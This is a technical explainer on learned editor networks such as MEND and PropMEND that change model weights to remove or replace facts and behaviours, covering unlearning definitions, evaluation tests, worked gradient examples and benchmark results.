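# Learned editor networks for removing unwanted capabilities from trained models

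## What a learned editor is and what counts as removal

A learned editor is a neural network whose output is a change to the weights of another neural network, the base model. Companies that run language models and image generators sometimes need to remove something from them, such as a private person's address, a tendency to produce stereotyped sentences, or a celebrity's likeness. Retraining the base model without the relevant data is usually too expensive, and optimising it afresh for each request is slow. Engineers instead train a learned editor once on many sample requests, after which each new request takes little more than one run of the editor. Whether the resulting edit counts as removal is disputed.

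### Weights, gradients and adapters

A neural network multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and repeats this over many layers. Most of the weights are arranged in large matrices. In a language model, the final output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Whatever the model retains from its training data is stored in the weights. Each fact is spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to many other facts.

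Training sets the weights by means of a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Training repeats this step over an enormous dataset. Fine-tuning does the same thing, but starts from a trained model and uses a smaller, more specific dataset. Reversing the sign of the step, which is called gradient ascent, makes the model worse at the chosen examples and is the bluntest way to stop it from producing something.

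Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each adapted version is as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a smaller alternative, the low-rank adapter. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a learned product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. GPT-3 has 12,288 × 12,288 matrices with about 151 million entries each, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 entries in total. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the stored file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

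That compactness matters for learned editors because a network that generates a weight change has to output every number in it. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) gave the name hypernetwork to a network that generates another network's weights. A hypernetwork's input can be almost anything that identifies the job, including task descriptions, class identities and plain noise (*A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, 2026). A learned editor takes an edit request as input and outputs a change to existing weights. Some editors take the text of the request or the name of a concept. Others, as *HiEdit* (2026) describes them, take the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the request would use and transform it into a better update.

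### Two stages

Suppose a language model trained on web pages completes "Anna Reyes lives at" with the real street address of a private person, and she asks to have it removed. A learned editor can handle her request only after long training on other people's requests.

One step of that stage runs as follows. The engineers draw a sample request and feed it to the editor, which outputs a weight change. They add the change to a copy of the base model and run the copy on two kinds of input. One kind tests whether the change did what the request asked for; the other tests whether behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. Both results enter a loss, and the gradient of that loss passes back through the changed copy into the editor's own weights, which are the only ones that learn. If θ stands for the base model's weights, φ for the editor's and E(r; φ) for the change that the editor outputs for request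 r, training looks for the φ that minimises the average over many requests of

L_request(θ + E(r; φ)) + λ · L_elsewhere(θ, θ + E(r; φ))

where λ sets how much the second term counts. *PropMEND* (2025) lays out this scheme for MEND, the best-known editor of the gradient-taking kind, which replaces facts. There the first term scores the new answer on a reworded question, and the second measures how far the output moves on an unrelated question drawn at random.

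In the second stage, φ stays fixed. The editor takes Ms Reyes's request and outputs a weight change, which the operator adds to the base model. Editors that take a gradient as input first need one backward pass through the base model, but no repeated optimisation.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much faster a learned editor can be than optimisation, although its hypernetwork adds knowledge rather than removing it. The hypernetwork turns a document into a low-rank adapter, which lets the base model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. On a benchmark of long documents, one update took about 0.2 seconds and scored 0.86, where 1 is the score of the base model with the document in its prompt. Optimising an adapter for each document took about 40 seconds and scored 0.90 when the optimiser had the test question. When it had 25 generated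 questions instead, optimisation took over seven minutes and scored 0.75.

However, the first stage is worthwhile only if the editor later saves more time than it took to train. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* and trained editors for models of over 10 billion weights in less than a day on one graphics processor. If an editor takes a day to train and then saves 40 seconds per request, it breaks even after roughly 2,160 requests. In *UnHype*, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to removal, using a hypernetwork that outputs adapters for erasing concepts from image generators. They point out that erasing 100 celebrities one at a time takes 100 training runs, but acknowledge that for one or a few concepts their method takes about as much computation as ordinary adapter training.

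The two main alternatives do not train an editor network beforehand. Gradient-based unlearning optimises the base model's weights for each request, using a loss that combines terms for forgetting some data and retaining other data. Direct editing methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, use a formula to compute the change to a chosen layer.

### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which behaviour should stay the same. Strictly, the retain set is all the training data except the forget set. That is nearly the whole corpus in practice, so methods use a small sample of it, as *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains.

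The usual standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so the formal definition compares distributions of models. Exact unlearning requires that editing the original model yield the same distribution as retraining. Approximate unlearning allows a stated gap. One common version, borrowed from differential privacy, requires for every set S of possible models that

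P(edited model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. At ε = δ = 0 the distributions coincide.

A model can meet this standard and still produce what someone asked to have deleted, which that person might not expect. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that information can't be deleted from a model like a row from a database, and that even perfect retraining guarantees nothing about outputs. A generator retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason with a toy dataset of shapes, in which the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still classifies the circles correctly, because plenty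 of other circles remain, but fails on the star, because the dataset had few others like it. An address that appeared on only one web page is like the star. If forty directories repeat the address and the forget set covers one of them, the retrained model will still produce it, and by the strict definition it should.

Retraining can also harm third parties. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes experiments in which models were fine-tuned again without the e-mail addresses that an attacker had extracted. The new models leaked other people's addresses that the earlier ones had not. Deleting addresses at random could have the same effect.

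### Suppression, removal and a disputed word

Many papers that report "unlearning" never compare their result with a retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "machine unlearning" should be reserved for the claim that an edited model is indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. It may still be worth training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling its internal representations or overwriting one fact with another, but they think each of these needs its own name and baseline.

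By this criterion, most learned editors do not perform unlearning, because their loss rewards a new answer or a refusal and does not compare the edited model with a retrained one. They would meet the criterion only if their training targets came from retrained models.

The argument also applies to what Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning traces from a competitor's system, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If the developer later has to unlearn the traces, a model that refuses the questions in that dataset would pass many current evaluations while keeping the whole benefit. True unlearning must remove whatever part of the benefit a model retrained without the traces would lack, and should preserve any ability the retrained model would have.

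The standard therefore conflicts with the way editors learn. The L_elsewhere term in the training loss keeps the edited model close to the *base* model on unrelated inputs, including mathematics, so it preserves the gains that unlearning would have to give up. The conflict can be serious for large forget sets, but it hardly arises for a single street address, since nothing else of value depends on it.

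Yoon and colleagues answer several objections. One is that most operators only need the model not to disclose the information. They accept this as a legitimate aim but deny that it amounts to removing the data's influence. Another is that nobody can retrain a frontier model to check a deletion request. They reply that authors should then name a proxy, such as a checkpoint from before the forget set entered training, or make a weaker claim. That seems right as a rule for wording claims, but it helps less with requests that have no forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or capability may come from training records that nobody can identify. Researchers also use different terms. Triantafillou and colleagues draw much the same distinction but call the retraining standard "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole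 concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample.

A more practical distinction, between suppression and removal, doesn't require a retrained model. Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing, while removal also leaves nothing from which someone could easily restore it. A method intended to remove a behaviour may only suppress it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey evidence that this is mostly what gradient ascent does. After such training, a model's internal representations of forget-set questions form a separate cluster, so the model still distinguishes them from other questions, and it can also fail to answer an ordinary question placed next to one of them. Hu, Tian and colleagues likewise found that private information reported as forgotten often remained in the weights.

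The problem is easy to see in learned editors that output adapters, because the base matrix W stays fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues count it as an advantage that subtracting BA restores W. Anyone who holds both the edited weights and the adapter can therefore undo the edit exactly. This may not matter for a company that serves the model over the internet and keeps the files private, and Ren and colleagues allow that suppression is enough for many deployments. If the company publishes the weights, it has to merge the adapter first and withhold the original weights. Even then, the merged weights may contain enough information to recover the address.

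### Four tests

The narrowest test is to ask the edited model the question from the edit request and check whether the reply contains Ms Reyes's address. Scoring is easy when an editor replaces a fact, because there is a new right answer. Mitchell and colleagues, who call success on this test reliability, check whether a model that used to name Theresa May as British prime minister now names Boris Johnson. A removal has no single right answer. A refusal, a vague reply and an invented address all leave out the true address, but the invented one may be somebody else's home. A lower probability for the true address is also not always better, because the right probability is the one it would have in a model that never trained on it.

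Locality is how little the edit changes the model's output on inputs unrelated to the request. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the base model and the edited model give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. A question about the capital of Peru is an easy check. A question about the address of the city library, or the title of an article that Ms Reyes published under her own name, is harder because it shares wording or a person with the request. Almost all questions drawn at random are easy checks.

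Paraphrase generalization is how far the edit holds for other wordings. If the model refuses "What is Anna Reyes's address?" but answers "Where should I send a parcel for Anna Reyes?", the edit has blocked one wording of the question without removing the fact. To test for this, the dataset from Hu, Tian and colleagues includes 400 fictitious people with four private attributes each, such as a postcode or a social insurance number, and four wordings of the question for every attribute. Paraphrase generalization can conflict with locality, since an edit that spreads to more wordings can also spread to questions it shouldn't affect.

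Durability is how well the edit survives later training. That training may have an unrelated purpose, as when a customer fine-tunes the model to write invoices, or it may be relearning, a deliberate attempt to recover the address. A private address suits this test because nobody can infer one person's address from another's. If fine-tuning on *other* people's addresses makes the model produce Ms Reyes's, the information must still have been in the weights after the edit. With general knowledge the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have derived the answer anew. Durability is the most direct test of removal, since an edit that only suppresses information can pass the other three tests in full.

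Xu and colleagues use six kinds of evidence. Most correspond to these four tests, though they list resistance to attack separately. Their last item, completeness, falls outside the four. It concerns whether the information also survives in search indexes, caches or an agent's stored memory, where changing the weights cannot remove it.

### Facts, behaviours and capabilities

The tests are easiest to apply to a single fact, such as Ms Reyes's address. The address is one short string that came from a few pages, and little else depends on it.

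A behaviour, such as preferring stereotyped sentences or complying with dangerous requests, has no such outline. The forget set can only contain examples of it, and the edit must also work on cases outside those examples. Somebody must also decide where the behaviour ends, because this can't be determined from a dataset. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget how to help with bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry.

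A broad capability, such as skill in cyberattacks, is even harder to remove because it overlaps so much with legitimate knowledge of the same field. Researchers usually measure its loss by a drop in scores on exam-like questions, but suppressing the capability without removing it can also lower those scores.

Learned editors have been used longest on single facts, where they have mostly replaced one answer with another. They have been tried much less on behaviours and image concepts, and hardly at all on broad capabilities. This is probably partly because editors are trained on many sample edits. Mitchell and colleagues could generate about 68,000 for one dataset by pairing text passages with alternative continuations, but nobody has a list of 68,000 distinct broad capabilities, each with its own forget set and test.

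## How an editor network turns a gradient into a weight change

Mitchell and colleagues built MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) to replace one answer with another, and all their experiments concern replacement. But an editor for removal can use the same method, because MEND learns a general way to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a more precise weight change. The main obstacle is the size of the gradient.

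### The size problem

The gradient of a d × d weight matrix has d² entries. In large language models d is around 10,000, so the gradient of a single matrix has about 100 million entries. The simplest editor would be one linear layer that takes these entries and returns a change for every weight in the matrix. It would need one parameter for each pair of input and output, or d⁴ in total, which is about 10 quadrillion.

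Restricting the editor's output still leaves the editor very large. If it returns only a rank-1 change, which is a column of d numbers multiplied by a row of d numbers, it has 2d outputs. A linear map from the gradient's d² entries to those outputs needs d² × 2d = 2d³ weights. For d = 10,000 that is 2 trillion weights to edit one matrix, more than eleven times the size of GPT-3. Compressing the linear map to rank r reduces the count to r(d² + 2d), which is still over 100 million for each unit of rank.

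MEND avoids the problem because a fine-tuning gradient is never an arbitrary matrix.

### The gradient as two vectors

For a single token, the layer takes in a list u of d numbers and outputs z = Wu. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, so that δ_i is the rate at which the loss would change if the i-th output rose slightly. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, produces δ as it works backwards from the loss through the layers.

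The weight W_ij affects only the i-th output, and raising it slightly raises that output u_j times as much. The loss therefore changes at the rate

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i u_j

and the whole gradient is the outer product δuᵀ. All 100 million entries follow from the 20,000 numbers in u and δ. An editor that takes these two vectors as input loses nothing, and it needs 2d inputs where the naive design needed d².

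An edit request usually has more than one token. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gradient for n tokens is the sum of n such products, one per token, and so has rank at most n. *PropMEND* describes the gradient in MEND as a rank-1 matrix, which is exact only for a single token. MEND runs its editor on each token's u and δ separately and adds up the results. A request of 20 tokens involves 400,000 numbers per matrix, still far fewer than 100 million.

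The two vectors have different roles. If a step of size α subtracts αδuᵀ from the weights, the layer's output for some other input v changes by

−α δ (u · v)

where u · v measures how much the two inputs overlap. So u determines which inputs the change affects, and δ determines what happens to the output when it does. Katz and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in the feed-forward blocks of a language model, each of which has two weight matrices. A gradient step adds copies of the input to the first matrix, or subtracts them, which alters how strongly the block responds when a similar input returns. The step on the second matrix moves the block's output towards the target token. They call this "imprint and shift".

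The formula also explains why plain fine-tuning on one example tends to change the answers to other questions. Any two English questions have much in common, so u · v is rarely zero. An editor can reduce the damage by changing u before it forms the product.

### Inside the editor

MEND first standardises its inputs. From each number in u and δ it subtracts the average over the training edits, and then it divides by the standard deviation. Activations and gradients can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, which would otherwise make the editor hard to train. It then joins the two vectors into one vector x of length 2d and computes

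h = x + ReLU(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁x + b) + o₁)

[ũ, δ̃] = h + ReLU(s₂ ⊙ (U₂V₂h) + o₂)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The result has the same length as x, and MEND splits it into a new input vector ũ and a new output gradient δ̃.

U₁V₁ and U₂V₂ are low-rank layers like those in LoRA. If d = 10,000 and the rank is 1,000, for example, the two layers have 80 million weights in total, which is 25,000 times fewer than the 2 trillion in the naive design.

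Each line of the formula also adds its input back in, which is called a residual connection. U₁ and U₂ start as zeros, so at the start of training both ReLU terms are zero and the editor returns the standardised vectors unchanged. The first edits are therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning steps, and training only has to find corrections to them. Mitchell and colleagues initialised the editor as the identity function because random starting weights would throw away useful information in the gradient.

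Layers whose matrices have equal shape share one editor. In a feed-forward block the first matrix usually widens the vector and the second narrows it again, so two editors are enough for all the blocks of a model. The scales s and offsets o are separate for each layer, which leaves room for some specialisation at the cost of a few extra vectors. Each layer also has its own learned step size α. The edited weights are

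W̃ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ

with the sum running over the tokens of the request. In the standard configuration, as *PropMEND* notes, MEND edits only the feed-forward matrices of the top three layers.

### A two-by-two example

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). If a token's input to the layer is u = (2, 1), the output is (2.5, 1). If backpropagation gives δ = (0.5, −1), lowering the first output and raising the second would reduce the loss. The gradient δuᵀ has rows (1, 0.5) and (−2, −1), and an ordinary fine-tuning step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of it from the weight matrix.

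Suppose the first input number is high for nearly every question, with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1, while the second is high only for questions about Anna Reyes, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Standardising turns u into (0.2, 2). If both entries of δ have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, δ becomes (1, −2). If the editor's trained layers then add 0.5 to the second entry of u and change nothing else, ũ = (0.2, 2.5) and δ̃ = (1, −2). Their outer product has the rows (0.2, 2.5) and (−0.4, −5). With a learned step size of 0.1, the editor subtracts a tenth of this matrix from the weights.

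| | Weights (by row) | Output for the request, u = (2, 1) | Output for an unrelated input, v = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0.5), (0, 1) | (2.5, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning step | (0.9, 0.45), (0.2, 1.1) | (2.25, 1.5) | (1.8, 0.4) |
| Editor's update | (0.98, 0.25), (0.04, 1.5) | (2.21, 1.58) | (1.96, 0.08) |

Both updates move the output for the request in the right direction by about the same amount, but the editor's update moves the output for the unrelated input a fifth as far as the other update does. Most of the gain in this small case comes from standardising, which shrinks whatever all questions have in common.

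### The training loop

To see how MEND implements the general two-term scheme, suppose the sample request is to answer "What is the capital of Namibia?" with "Windhoek".

1. Run the base model on the question, compute the loss −log p(Windhoek), and record u and δ at every layer that the editor may change.
2. Pass these vectors through the editor and form the edited weights W̃.
3. Measure −log p(Windhoek) in the edited model on a paraphrase, such as "Which city is Namibia's capital?", and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model on an unrelated question.
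4. Backpropagate a weighted total of the two into the editor's weights and step sizes, and discard W̃.

With x′ for the paraphrase, y for the new answer and x_loc for the unrelated question, the total is

L = c · (−log p_W̃(y | x′)) + KL(p_W(· | x_loc) ‖ p_W̃(· | x_loc))

where c is typically 0.1. That gives locality ten times the weight of the edit itself.

Step 1 computes the gradient from one wording of a question, and step 3 computes the loss on another. An update that fixed only the original wording would therefore have a high loss, so the editor has to find changes that also work on paraphrases. But the loss covers only paraphrases and unrelated questions, so the editor isn't trained to handle questions that are related to the original but don't paraphrase it.

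Step 4 takes less computation than it may seem to, because only the editor is trained and u and δ can be treated as constants. Backpropagation runs from the loss to W̃, then to ũ and δ̃, and then into the editor. Unlike one of its two predecessors, MEND doesn't require computing how the original gradient would change if the base model's weights were different.

### The two predecessors

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach in *Editable Neural Networks*. They used a simple editor, at most ten steps of ordinary gradient descent, and trained the base model so that those steps would work well. Their loss adds two terms to the model's usual objective. The first is positive if the edit has not succeeded within the allowed number of steps, and the second is the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit.

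They first tested it on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, by assigning random labels to test images. Without special training, each edit with the best version of gradient descent changed the test error rate by 1.77 percentage points on average. After editable training, this fell to 0.86 points, and the classifier's ordinary error rate hardly changed (6.31% against 6.3%). Giving locality more weight in training reduced the average change to 0.65 points but raised the ordinary error rate to 7.19%. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, they fine-tuned a finished network in under 48 hours on one graphics processor, after which an edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

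The method needs access to the base model's training, or at least a long round of fine-tuning, before it can make its first edit. A model already in use must therefore be replaced with a different one before it can be edited. The training also has to differentiate through the gradient steps, which takes a lot of memory. Mitchell and colleagues could not run it on the largest models in their comparison.

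In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) left the base model alone and trained a separate network, KnowledgeEditor. A small recurrent network processes the text of the question, the old answer and the new one, and condenses them into a single vector. From this vector, further small networks compute a change to each weight matrix:

ΔW = gate × (mask ⊙ gradient + offset)

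The gate is one number between 0 and 1. The mask and the offset are matrices, but each is an outer product of two vectors, which keeps the editor's output small. Even so, the editor had 54 million weights for a base model with 110 million, and 67 million for a base model with 139 million.

Without the gradient in the formula, training took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy on fact-checking, and never reached it on question answering. Yet the editor's finished updates had almost no correlation with the raw gradient (average cosine similarity −0.02). De Cao and colleagues suggest that the editor may have learned to project the gradient onto a direction that does less harm, though they add that any two directions may look unrelated in a space this large.

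Their comparison of constraints has had more lasting influence than their architecture. When they penalised the size of the weight change, on the theory that small changes do little damage, only 47% of unrelated answers in question answering stayed the same. Constraining the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the edit preserved 98.7% of them, and 94.7% of edits succeeded. Fine-tuning all layers succeeded every time but preserved only 67.6% of unrelated answers. Adding paraphrases to the training raised accuracy on reworded fact-checking claims from 82.7% to 95.3%. MEND kept both the KL term and the paraphrases.

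### MEND's results

Mitchell and colleagues compared the editors on two kinds of task. The GPT models had to continue a Wikipedia passage with a given alternative text, and the T5 models had to give a new answer to a factual question. Edit success is the share of cases, including reworded ones, in which the edited model produces the new output.

| Edit success | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | GPT-J (6 billion) | T5-XL (2.8 billion) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
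|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

KnowledgeEditor failed almost completely at this scale. This may be partly because its mask uses a softmax, whose outputs add up to one. In a matrix with thousands of columns, the mask therefore multiplies gradient entries by less than a thousandth on average, and the rest of the editor must learn to compensate.

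MEND also damaged the GPT models less than fine-tuning did. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.057 on GPT-Neo and 0.031 on GPT-J, compared with 0.195 and 0.125 for fine-tuning. The T5 results are less impressive, since plain fine-tuning came within two points of MEND on the largest T5 model and neither method did measurable harm. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the T5 models had not finished learning the question-answering task, so any edit also gave them useful extra training.

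Other methods sometimes did better than MEND on small models. With distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, the method of Sinitsin and colleagues succeeded in 93% of cases and raised perplexity by 0.094, while MEND succeeded in 86% and raised it by 0.225. MEND's advantage was that it could still run on models a hundred times larger.

In ablations on the same small model, Mitchell and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time. Edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without standardised inputs, and to 0.27 when the editor did not start at the identity. On question answering with BART, a model of 139 million weights, the same omissions lowered edit success by only a few points, so how much these parts matter depends heavily on the task. Sharing editors between layers had little effect on quality. A smaller version of the editor, which transformed only the shorter of the two vectors,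 still reached 0.80 on distilGPT-2. That is encouraging for very large models, where the editor's own size becomes a burden.

All of these base models are small and old by present standards. Some later evidence comes from other teams. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND took 98 seconds to apply 10,000 updates to GPT-J, or about a hundredth of a second each. Applying so many updates at once is a separate difficulty, which later editors such as MALMEN and RLEdit address. In the tests for *PropMEND*, MEND raised the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 11.6% to 64.5% on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the new fact. On questions that needed a further step of reasoning, it fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.2%.

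### From replacement to removal

MEND's input gradient comes from the loss −log p(new answer), but a request to delete Ms Reyes's address doesn't include a new answer. The operator can supply a substitute, such as "I don't know", or ask only that the address become less likely. This choice changes δ and therefore everything the editor receives.

In Katz and colleagues' formula, δ at the model's final output equals p − 1 for the target token and p for every other token, where p is the token's current probability. If the model gives the first token of the address a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.01, and the target is "I don't know", then δ is +0.9 for the address token and −0.99 for "I". A gradient step therefore lowers the probability of the address token and raises that of "I". *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) uses targets of this kind to turn unlearning requests into ordinary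 edits.

Gradient ascent on the address lowers its probability without giving the model a substitute to learn. The value for the address token is only +0.1, and the other tokens share −0.1 in proportion to their current probabilities. The push against the address is a ninth as strong as it is with a substitute, and the lost probability goes to whatever the model ranked next. The push also grows towards 1 as the address becomes less likely, so ascent has no natural stopping point. Minimising p instead of log p avoids this because the gradient fades as p approaches zero.

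*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step of gradient ascent can meet a formal criterion for unlearning, but only in linear predictors and two-layer networks under certain assumptions. In large language models, gradient ascent mostly suppresses capabilities rather than removing them because, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains, it does not reverse the original training.

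A substitute answer isn't reliably better, however. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) compared such objectives in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, using the direct editing methods ROME and MEMIT rather than a learned editor. They looked for the deleted answer in the model's intermediate layers, allowing 20 guesses. With ROME on one dataset, they recovered 37% of the answers after substituting a meaningless word and 22% after minimising the answer's probability. On a second dataset the order reversed, with 37% recovered after substitution and 41% after minimisation.

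For a learned editor, the loss on the paraphrase in step 3 probably matters more than the input gradient, because it determines what the editor learns to do with any gradient. The input gradient can come from a different loss. *PropMEND* takes its gradient from a statement of a fact and trains on questions that depend on that fact. Engineers could likewise feed an editor the gradient from the sentence that contains Ms Reyes's address, and train it to return an update that makes the model decline to give the address across many wordings of the request.

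## What decides how far an edit spreads

Nobody lists in advance every question an edit should affect, so a learned editor has to learn from training examples how far its edits should spread. MEND's training covers only rewordings, where the answer should change, and unrelated questions, where it should not. It leaves out questions about neighbouring facts, which should stay the same, and about facts that follow from the edited one, which should change. The base model also matters, because changing a strongly encoded fact takes a stronger edit.

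### Why random questions protect neighbours poorly

Suppose an operator wants to remove Anna Reyes's address from a model but keep the title of an article she published. Imagine a layer whose input is only two numbers. The first is 1 if the text concerns Ms Reyes, the second is 1 if the text asks for an address, and each is 0 otherwise. For three possible edits, the table's last three columns give the overlap ũ · v, which determines how strongly the edit affects a question.

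| Question | v | ũ = (1, 1) | ũ = (2, 0) | ũ = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Anna Reyes live? | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Which article did Anna Reyes publish? | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| What is the city library's address? | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three edits have the same loss if it covers only the address question, its rewordings and the capital of Peru. But (2, 0) affects every other fact about Ms Reyes as much as her address, and (0, 2) affects every question about an address. Like the Peru question, almost any question drawn at random concerns neither Ms Reyes nor an address. MEND's standard training takes its unrelated questions from a large general collection, where the chance of drawing another fact about the same person is close to zero.

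Adding neighbours to the training would expose the difference but could not solve the problem in this layer. An edit's overlap with the address question is always the sum of its overlaps with the two neighbours, so any edit that affects the address question must also affect at least one neighbour. The layer would need a third number that is high only for the combination of Ms Reyes and an address. Real layers have thousands of numbers, and some probably respond to such combinations, but only a loss that includes neighbours trains the editor to use them.

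### MEND on CounterFact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a benchmark that measures how far an edit spreads. Each of its 21,919 records contains a true answer, a false one to replace it, two rewordings of the edited question, and ten neighbouring questions for which the old answer is still correct. For an edit to the location of the Eiffel Tower, the neighbouring questions are about the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées, which are still in Paris. The paraphrase score is the share of rewordings for which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The neighbour score is the share of neighbouring questions for which the old answer remains more probable.

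These results all concern replacement, and they are dated because the base models are GPT-2 XL, from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, from 2021 with 6 billion.

| Base model and editor | Edits at once | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND trained on CounterFact | 1 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
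| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 1 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 10,000 | 18.5 | 83.0 |

A single MEND edit halved GPT-2 XL's neighbour score, which measures whether the model keeps its facts about closely related subjects. On an older benchmark that checks one randomly drawn fact, accuracy only fell from 24.2% to 24.1%. Meng and colleagues had expected the older benchmark to miss the damage, because edits are most likely to damage facts about these related subjects and a random draw seldom includes one.

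The version of MEND trained on CounterFact itself did far better on paraphrases but almost always gave the wrong answer for neighbours. This is probably because CounterFact builds its questions from a few templates per relation, so a question about a neighbour differs from one about the edited fact only in the name. An editor can learn to change the answer for every wording of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" by reacting to the template and ignoring the name, which would be the (0, 2) edit from the small example.

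An edit can also be too narrow and too broad at once. Meng and colleagues used MEND to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model described Curie as an expert in medicine in response to one prompt, but in response to another it said he worked on neutrons with a fellow physicist. It also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. In a removal, the corresponding failure would probably be a model that refuses to give the library's address but reveals Ms Reyes's when someone asks where to send her a parcel.

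The last row of the table comes from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* and shows why a locality score means little by itself. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, MEND matched the unedited model on neighbours because it had changed almost nothing. In that experiment, MEND's performance was already falling rapidly at six edits.

### Facts that follow from the edited one

If a model learns that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister, it should also change its answer about the prime minister's party. Training an editor on paraphrases of the new fact doesn't teach it to do this. *PropMEND* (2025) therefore replaces the paraphrases in the editor's training loss with questions that combine the new fact with something the base model already knew.

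One test used RippleEdit, a dataset of edits with questions about their consequences. On questions whose answers did not appear in the new statement, Llama-3.2-1B scored 9.2% before editing and 22.4% after a PropMEND edit. MEMIT, the best of the other methods that change weights, reached 12.7%. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%, so the low scores are probably due in part to the base model, which often didn't know the second fact that the question required.

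RippleEdit also includes questions whose answers should stay the same after an edit, including some about other facts on the edited subject. Where the answer was not in the new statement, MEND lowered accuracy on these questions from 27.7% to 23.6%, while PropMEND raised it to 35.4%. A perfectly local edit would have left accuracy at 27.7%, so neither method was fully local. The rise under PropMEND suggests that the editor had also learned to improve the model on this type of question in general.

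A second dataset avoids the problem of missing knowledge by linking an invented person to well-known entities, such as countries and companies. For example, the model learns that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, then has to name the currency of his birth country. The base model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B. "New" in the table means that the real-world entity or the relation, such as a country's currency, did not appear in the editor's training.

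| Correct answers (%) | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

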